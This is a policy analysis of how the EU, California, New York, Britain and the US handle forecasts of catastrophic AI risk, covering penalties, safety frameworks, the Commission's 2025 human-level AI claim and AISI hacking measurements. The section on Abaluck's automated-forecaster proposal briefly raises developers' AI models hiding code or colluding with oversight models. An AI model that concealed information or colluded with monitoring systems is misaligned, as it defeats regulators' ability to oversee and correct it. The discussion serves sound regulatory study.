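Securities law covers what a developer tells its investors. The European Union, California and New York have also made rules about what the largest developers tell regulators and the public about catastrophic risk. Only the EU has a rule that calls for dated forecasts, and developers can opt out of it. California can fine developers that break their own published safety policies, and New York will be able to from January 2027.

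### The European duty to estimate dates

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet those duties, and published it in July 2025. The rules on catastrophic risk are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

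A company that signs this chapter must write a safety policy, called a Framework, that divides each major risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The Framework must include at least one tier that the company's model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier. Under Measure 1.1, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

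For example, a signatory might forecast a 20% chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks by June 2027 and a 50% chance by December (invented figures). That would be more useful than most of the forecasts developers have published, but the public may never see it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the full Framework within five business days after the company approves it. Everyone else gets at most a summary, which the company has to publish only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and that could easily include the expected date of its next big model.

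Signatories must keep the Framework up to date, reassessing it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They must also record how and why they changed it, so the AI Office can see each revision and the reason for it. The Office could apply Nordhaus's test to the dates, but at one revision a year that would take a long time.

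A signatory faces no penalty for an estimate that turns out wrong. The chapter's opening principles state that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". A poor forecasting record might still have consequences, because signatories must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin has to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose models kept reaching dangerous tiers earlier than it had predicted should arguably leave a wider margin.

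Forecasts have more force under Measure 4.2. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict access or take other measures before going further. A forecast alone triggers this duty, as it did in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. But the signatory makes the forecast and decides what is acceptable, so it has the same incentive not to report a risk.

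Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, usually by the time they release it. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold, and describe how its models may change over the next six months. These conditions could be easier to check than a predicted date. If a company wrote that its argument would fail once outsiders could reliably get past its filters, a few public demonstrations could show that this had happened, and the company would then have to update its report.

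The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office was equipped to use such information. In a statement published with the chapter, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### The fines behind a voluntary code

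A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act, but it may show its compliance in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act doesn't require companies to estimate when a model will become more dangerous, so a company can avoid making that forecast by not signing. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but most of its large competitors signed. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital rules, reported 29 signatories that February, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

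Under the Act, suppliers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later, with powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls. (The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI systems concerns a different part of the Act.)

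Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or gave misleading information in reply to a formal request. Breaking a promise made under the Code isn't an offence in itself, but the Commission must take such promises into account when it sets a fine.

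### Safety policies in California and New York

California's governor signed *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, started training or plan to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

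SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

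A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its approach to risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

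The developer also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework. This ban could cover a blog post, because it isn't limited to official filings. It probably wouldn't cover Amodei's 25%, because his figure includes the risk from every developer's models. Good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong doesn't violate the ban if the developer had sensible grounds for it. Smaller frontier developers must obey the ban too, but the law's penalties apply only to large ones.

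New York's governor signed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same thresholds and good-faith exception as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

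New York's law is stricter than California's in several respects. The penalty for a repeat violation can be three times as high. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, a phrase that California's law doesn't include. The state's new AI office can also add reporting requirements, so it could in principle require dated forecasts like those in the EU.

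| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | required only of companies that sign the Code | not required | not required |
| Breaking one's own safety policy | may be evidence of a breach of the Act | a violation | a violation |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
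| Who can seek or impose it | the Commission | the state attorney general | the state attorney general |
| In force | duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### One release under each set of rules

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue predicts in February 2027 that within six months one of its models will be able to attack well-defended companies by itself. It adds that such a model will need a filter to block hacking requests. In July it has the model, but a rival is about to launch a similar one, so it releases its own without the filter and gains $40 million by doing so. (All the figures are invented.)

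If the developer has signed the EU Code, the AI Office already has its forecast and the list of safeguards for that tier. The developer would have to show that other measures made the risk acceptable. If it couldn't, the Commission could argue that it had broken the Act's requirement to reduce systemic risk, and could fine it up to 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. The forecast's accuracy wouldn't matter, but the forecast would help to prove negligence by showing that the developer had foreseen the danger. A developer that hadn't signed would face the same maximum fine, but the Commission would have to find its evidence elsewhere.

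In California, releasing the model without the filter would be a violation if the developer's published framework required the filter. If the developer had mentioned it only in a blog post, the state would have to show that the post was false or misleading. A developer that sincerely planned in February to build the filter and changed its mind in July could rely on the good-faith exception, but it would still break the law if it claimed at release that the filter was in place.

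The developer could also rewrite its framework before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but doesn't specify which version it must follow in the meantime. The developer would at least have to explain publicly why it no longer thought the filter necessary. The same is true in New York, which has an identical 30-day rule.

In the terms used earlier, g is $40 million, and the law adds to k. Under EU law, a company that cares only about money would keep the filter if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 40/600, or about 7%. In California, it would come out $39 million ahead by dropping the filter even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, which is less than seven minutes' revenue at Anthropic's October sales rate of about $81 billion a year. California would need to prove more than 40 violations to turn the gain into a loss,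 and New York would need to prove more than 14 (fines for the first 14 would total 1 + 13 × 3 = $40 million). A prosecutor might try to count each day or each false statement as a separate violation, but neither state has specified how to count them.

The American penalties are therefore too small to stop a profitable release by themselves. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety policy could hurt it much more, by driving away customers and staff. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, so a company can't count on keeping a damaging internal forecast secret.

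No fine under any of these rules has become public. New York's act isn't yet in force, and the Commission has had its powers only since August 2026. California has had longer to enforce its law, and OpenAI's work on Astra would have been an obvious case to examine, since it is unclear whether the company followed its own rule about halting development. It is also unclear which document a court would treat as OpenAI's framework, because the company has published a separate one explaining how its practices fit the new laws. California will begin publishing annual summaries of serious safety incidents in 2027, but these will be anonymous, so outsiders may still not know which company was involved.

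### Will companies publish less?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to write policies that are hard to break. A developer could promise "appropriate safeguards," which it could hardly fail to provide, instead of promising to "block at least 95% of hacking requests in testing." It can also leave out anything the law doesn't require, including dates and probabilities, which neither state requires. The executives whom Graham and his colleagues surveyed were similarly cautious about what they disclosed.

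Fines of $1 million are unlikely to cause much of this caution. Companies probably have more to fear from lawsuits after an accident. In negligence law, a victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in a 1947 case that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the meteorologists' rule from earlier, C < p × L. A company that has published a high p and an enormous L has given the victim's lawyers two of the three numbers they need to argue that it should have taken a precaution.

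A victim who cites such a warning would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Staying silent only partly protects a developer, because courts also consider what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Once several leading developers have warned about a danger, one that stayed silent will struggle to argue that nobody could have known.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) offers some evidence of how companies respond to such laws. In it, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If only that document counts as its framework in California, Anthropic could depart from its voluntary policy without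 automatically breaking the law.

A court might not accept the distinction between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its SB 53 framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents either way.

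The separation also has innocent explanations. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the measures it considers most important instead of covering every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse than California does, such as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, so a single document covering both that and an accident that injures 51 people would be awkward to write. Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite of the voluntary policy seven months before California enacted SB 53, so the law can't have been his original reason. Anthropic has since begun publishing Risk Reports, in which it discloses more than it used to. Williams and Freund think the reports are broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect regulators to receive.

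The separation is therefore weak evidence that the law is making companies more guarded. Comparing the two documents line by line would provide better evidence. If Anthropic had put its specific thresholds and promises only in the voluntary document, and general language in the one the state can enforce, that would suggest a fear of liability. Researchers could also compare how policies changed after January 2026 at developers with revenue above and below $500 million. If the law causes vagueness, the larger developers' policies should have become vaguer relative to the smaller developers', but there are probably too few frontier developers for a reliable result.

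### Letting outside forecasts trigger the rules

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by not relying on the developers' own forecasts. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as forecasters. The models would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a developer's current or planned work continued.

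If the forecast probability rose above a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development of more advanced models while people carried out an audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. Abaluck argues that existing if-then commitments may take effect too late because they depend on capabilities that a model has already shown.

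Each forecast would need terms as precise as a betting-market contract's, so that a developer could not avoid being held to it by redefining "catastrophe". In his example, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards. Access to the model must have been a substantial cause of the deaths.

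The first difficulty is accuracy. Abaluck finds that the best AI models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison is indirect because people answered only the questions from July 2024, so he linked those to later questions through AI models that had answered both sets. He proposes adding superforecasters' estimates until the models catch up, and first testing the system on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores.

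Success on those events might not carry over to disasters. Suppose the forecasters gave a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 independent disasters and none happened. Statistically, the true average probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, three times the forecast. A regulator deciding whether to halt an industry would want to know which figure was right, but there will never be 1,000 independent chances of human extinction to test the forecasts against.

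Choosing the trigger is also difficult. Abaluck regards a 10% risk of extinction within a year as clearly intolerable, but leaves lower thresholds for separate analysis. He suggests that regulators might combine several risks by using the largest. Under that rule, two independent risks of 6% each would not reach a 10% trigger, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. Adding the risks would solve that problem, but would count disasters twice if they fell under both risks.

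Developers might also hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. He also worries that the developers' own AI models might hide code or collude with the forecasting models. He would use forecasting models from different sources and keep their identities secret from the developers, but he accepts that regulators probably couldn't prevent evasion entirely. Independent forecasters would estimate the risk instead of the developer, but the developer's employees would still write the research notes on which the estimate depends.

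## The European Commission's 2025 forecast of human-level AI

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. When campaigners asked for her evidence, the Commission cited three executives whose companies sell AI or the chips it runs on. The Commission, which enforces the AI Act, later sought billions for AI infrastructure and delayed some of its AI rules, but it had started planning both before she spoke.

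### One example in a budget speech

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen said that when negotiators agreed the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She gave this change as one example of why the EU's next seven-year budget should be easier to adjust. She complained that 90% of the current budget was committed from the start and that its flexible parts came to less than 4%.

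Her argument for keeping money in reserve would hold even if the new date were wrong. The expected date had moved by 24 years since the last budget negotiations, which was a good reason for a reserve, and it would be just as good a reason if the date moved back. She said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

The statement is hard to grade as a forecast. Von der Leyen didn't say who had expected 2050, gave no probability for 2026 and didn't define "approach". One person could say that AI was already approaching human reasoning when she spoke, and another could still deny it in 2030, without either misreading her.

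Others soon restated the claim in stronger terms. A post reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, was headlined *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. In *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), the news service MLex also wrote that she had claimed AI would reach human-level reasoning.

### Where the date came from

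The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who has won the Turing Award, computing's top prize. Two months before the speech, Anthropic had told the US government that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026.

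The Commission relied partly on executives, by its own account. But the reply shows what officials cited after someone asked, which may not be what the speechwriters used in May. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL found at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT. An official could have used ChatGPT while writing the speech, or months later to find support for a sentence von der Leyen had already delivered. Drafts and emails from May 2025 would show which happened.

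On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that a week later more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed it. In the letter's opening paragraphs, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), the signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also asked the Commission to test such claims properly and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

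Those paragraphs name the three executives but leave out Bengio, whose inclusion weakens the charge that the Commission had only repeated marketing. An executive's financial interest is a reason to check a forecast but doesn't prove the forecast wrong. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories also said no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have built a research intern makes von der Leyen's date look less far-fetched than it did when they wrote. But her wording is too vague for either side to claim that events have settled the matter.

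The Commission didn't retract the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said it was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This doesn't strictly contradict von der Leyen, who had said "approach". But she had given a date for what the Commission expected, and the spokesperson dropped the date while keeping the general point about fast progress, which makes this one of the quiet exits described at the start.

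### What changes when a government repeats a forecast

People who hear Altman predict rapid progress know that he sells AI and can give his prediction less weight. Von der Leyen said "we expect" and named no source, so her audience had no reason to treat her forecast the same way until a formal request for documents revealed that they should.

People who hear the Commission's forecast might also count the same evidence twice. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI by some date (odds of 1 to 4), and the executives' statements persuade her to double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Then the Commission announces the same date. If she takes this as independent confirmation and doubles the odds again, they become 4 to 4, or 50%. If the Commission was only repeating the executives, she should have stayed at 33%. The post that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced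 shows how readily people treat an official's words as fresh evidence. Its author found the statement "remarkable coming from the highest-ranking EU official" and took it as a sign that the range of acceptable opinion on AI policy had shifted.

The Commission also could do very little to make its forecast come true, because it doesn't build frontier models. When OpenAI names a date for an automated researcher, by contrast, it can plan to meet that date by assigning staff and chips to the work.

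Since the Commission regulates the companies it was quoting, the scientists warned that statements like this make its staff less able to assess what AI suppliers tell them. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office estimates of when their models will become more dangerous. An official who thinks one of those estimates is badly reasoned will find it more awkward to object if the president has already endorsed similar claims in public. Nobody has shown that this happened, and an early date could equally make officials stricter by persuading them that dangerous models are close.

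### The money

The decision closest to von der Leyen's argument came in July 2025, when the Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. She called it "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. But her case for flexibility would have been almost as strong without the sentence about AI, because in the May speech she had also cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, energy shortages and floods. Some of the budget's design was unrelated to technology. Euronews (2025) reported that she wanted to enlarge an existing fund that protects aid to Ukraine from the veto of a single member state.

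The Commission's spending on AI infrastructure began too early for the forecast to have caused it. In February 2025, three months before the speech, the Commission announced it would mobilise €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training models. By September it had received private proposals worth €230 billion, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*. In its AI Continent plan of April 2025, which Shrishak and Birhane quote, the Commission already expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission's belief that AI was advancing fast therefore seems to have led to both the spending and the speech.

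Shrishak and Birhane argue that speculation of this kind costs taxpayers money. They cite the Commission's chatbot project, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and the cloud contracts it runs on, for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The cloud payments predate the speech, and whether an office chatbot is worth buying doesn't depend on whether AI is about to match human reasoning. Their quotation from the AI Continent plan is better evidence, because the Commission wrote the expectation into that policy document.

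Early in 2026 the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European AI models. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the EU's approach as largely a copy of the American strategy of building computing infrastructure and pursuing AGI, but with much less money. If so, wanting to catch up with the United States is enough to explain the competition.

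### The delayed rules

On 27 July 2026 a law known as the Omnibus entered into force and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, the duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The high-risk rules that the Commission postponed depend mainly on what people use a system for, so the delay is weak evidence that it disregarded its own forecast of human-level AI in 2026. A simple program that only ranks CVs can be high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the separate rules for the most capable models, which cover the risk of people losing control of AI, became enforceable on 2 August 2026 as planned.

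A near date for human-level AI doesn't settle whether to delay the high-risk rules either. If AI is improving quickly, employers will hand more decisions to it, and job applicants will need protection sooner. But someone could also argue from the same improvement that European companies would fall behind while they work out how to comply. The Commission's main public argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

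The timing also makes it less likely that the forecast was a cause. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Commission's work programme of February 2025 had proposed simplifying the overlap between its digital laws, including the AI Act. On the day of the speech, Csernatoni (2025) published a paper for the Carnegie Endowment criticising the EU's "recent deregulatory shift". Ministers' representatives discussed the AI Act in June, and by 9 July campaigners were already protesting, in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). As negotiations on the final text approached, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission had claimed to be making. This complaint about how the EU made the law is serious, but it doesn't concern the forecast.

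| Decision | Start of the policy | Likely cause other than the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | competition with the US and China |
| More flexible budget | argued for in the same speech | war, disasters and the pandemic |
| Delay of high-risk duties | February 2025, as part of simplification | pressure from business, unfinished standards |
| Enforcement against the most capable models | 2024, in the AI Act | lawmakers had already fixed the date |

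### Did the forecast change anything?

The forecast does badly on the five tests. Most of these policies were under way before von der Leyen spoke. The Commission already wanted the computing centres, the flexible budget and the simpler rules, so it did not have to give up anything it preferred in order to pursue them. In the terms used earlier, g was not positive. No insider is known to have said that the forecast affected a decision, and the ICCL's request concerned the source of the claim, not its use.

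Preparing to supervise much more capable models would have been better evidence that the forecast constrained the Commission. After news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked how many officials worked on advanced AI. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended 100 for that unit. If each official costs €150,000 a year (an invented figure), 60 more would cost €9 million a year, less than 0.05% of the €20 billion for gigafactories.

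In late May 2026, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn what Mythos could do and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). At the end of July, the Commission introduced a team of 38 to enforce the rules on AI companies, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Both steps look more like reactions to events, or preparation for the August start date, than the work of an institution that had spent a year planning for near-human AI. But public bodies hire slowly, so this is only weak evidence that nobody was using the forecast to plan.

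Von der Leyen used a forecast that rested partly on Bengio's views to argue for a more flexible budget. Bengio drew a different lesson from rapid progress and signed an open letter, described by the Italian research centre CERNAI, urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over the most capable models.

### Who could have held the Commission to it

The European Parliament can question commissioners, amend the budget and, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss the whole Commission. Its members pressed the Commission on AI with the question about staffing, and some also challenged the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, to advise on speeding up the use of AI in industry (Euronews, 2026), but neither challenge concerned the forecast.

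The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. On 14 November 2025, the ICCL complained to the Ombudsman about the undisclosed use of ChatGPT, not about the forecast date. The Commission replied that staff use AI responsibly and under human oversight. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* notes that the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding. A finding for the ICCL could have changed how officials label their replies without correcting the forecast.

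Courts had even less basis for reviewing the forecast. The EU's judges can annul acts that have legal effects, and a remark in a speech has none. A taxpayer who thinks the Commission misjudged AI has no legal claim, unlike an investor misled by a prospectus. If the Commission had refused to release documents, the ICCL could have challenged that refusal in court.

Campaigners and journalists achieved the most. The ICCL obtained the names of the sources, and reporters obtained the statement that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI in 2026. The affair caused the Commission some embarrassment over a few days in November, which suggests that k was small.

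In 2026, von der Leyen continued to describe AI as urgent. At the G7 summit in June, she wrote that it was developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. In August, she told French employers that AI was "an economic and technological battle", as The National (2026) reported. In the reported remarks, she neither gave a new date nor assessed the old one. The Commission could still assess the forecast at the end of the year, but it would first have to decide what "approach human reasoning" meant.

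## British and American official risk assessments

Official bodies in Britain and the United States have put far more work into studying the risks from AI than the European Commission did for one remark in a budget speech. Both countries have laws that require officials to assess risks and to prepare for and cope with disasters, but neither country's law obliges its government to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

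### How Britain scores a disaster

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They estimate the chance of a deliberate attack over two years and of an accident or natural hazard over five. The impact score combines several kinds of harm, including deaths and economic cost.

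| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The scale suits floods and bombings better than the disasters people have in mind when they state a p(doom). A chemical accident that killed 2,000 people and a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would both score 5 for deaths.

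AI has no score of its own in either the 2023 or the 2025 register. In 2023 the government listed it as a "chronic risk", a long-term problem that can make other dangers worse, and gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. It later moved chronic risks to a separate document. Officials could have scored some AI scenarios. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a study in which 64 experts used the British method to assess five AI threats to Australia, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The study concluded that Australia's existing protections were inadequate.

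### Where the British duty ends

AI affects the register most directly through cyber attacks. In 2023 the government rated cyber attacks on infrastructure 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which means a 5–25% chance of a moderately harmful attack within two years.

Police forces, fire and ambulance services, councils and NHS hospitals draw on the national assessment when they assess risks in their own areas. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they must assess the risk of emergencies, keep emergency plans and arrange to warn the public. A hospital therefore has to plan how it would treat patients if an attack disabled its computers, and a council has to plan for a long power cut. If one of these bodies neglects its duties, a minister or another responder can take it to the High Court. Electricity, water and telephone companies have a lighter duty under the Act to cooperate and share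 information. Many of them must also protect their networks under separate rules that do not depend on the register.

The duty applies only to these organisations. The Act doesn't require ministers to make the attack less likely, and it places no duties on AI developers. Ministers may issue temporary emergency regulations if a disaster has happened or is about to, but they don't have to. A higher score doesn't create new duties either, though if officials raised the likelihood of a cyber attack from 4 to 5, hospitals would have a good reason to revise their plans.

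Suppose officials privately concluded that an AI system had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of disabling the power grid within two years. Hospitals would have to make sure their generators worked, but the law would not require ministers to act against the system's developer.

### The speed of AI hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, measures what the most advanced models can do. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Like METR, AISI measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Its measure covers hacking tasks and requires 80% reliability.

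In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. It isn't clear whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but a planner could easily use it as one. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage 16-minute tasks. Reaching 8 hours, 30 times as long, takes log₂(30) = 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months at the November estimate of 8 months per doubling, and 23 months at the February estimate of 4.7. A government that had planned around the November figure would have lost 16 months of preparation time when the estimate changed.

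The estimates are uncertain, though AISI found that leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger problem is that the test has become too easy for the models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In a separate test, a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. Those networks had no active defenders and the model started with access to them, so attacking a well-run company would be harder.

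AISI publishes the figures partly to help governments prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and recently published guidance on using AI to find software weaknesses. That guidance is the closest thing to a government action tied to the estimates, and businesses are free to ignore it. No published policy specifies what ministers will do if the doubling time falls to 4 months or a model completes a certain task, so AISI's tests have no equivalent of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

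Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said hacking capabilities were "advancing much faster than we expected" and already creating real risks for organisations, especially those with weak defences. By then, ministers had introduced a bill to strengthen the cyber security of essential services, but they had promised it in July 2024, long before AISI produced these estimates.

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. A government update on AI in September 2026 did not list a bill to do this. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had praised the institute for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of its thinking about AI. Ministers have accepted the evidence, at least in public, but have not committed to any response.

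### What Congress asked for

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation. The U.S. Code lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies as examples. The secretary of homeland security, together with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, must report to Congress on these threats. The report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether it will rise or fall in the next ten.

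The Act also requires three further steps.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report the assessment to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a strategy for catastrophes to each federal interagency operational plan | none |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | within a year of adding it |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | within a year of the exercise |

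The deadlines for the exercise and the final report each depend on the step before, so neither takes effect if officials never add the strategy to the plans.

The strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs when power, communications and health care had failed and state and local governments could barely function. Officials must write it whatever the assessment finds, so an estimated risk of 0.01% would create the same duty as one of 20%. Congress also gave the secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required a committee to report on whether the government's continuity plans were adequate for each risk it identified. That requirement, which is not in the final Act, would have connected the forecast more closely to the preparations.

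### An assessment without a number for AI

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on 31 October, ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress. The researchers noted that their results didn't necessarily reflect the department's opinion, so the government could publish a forecast without adopting it.

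Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.2% over the Act's 30-year period. They gave no such figure for AI, calling the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions and there is little evidence or rigorous modelling to estimate it from. The Act allows this omission because it requires separate estimates for each threat only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible".

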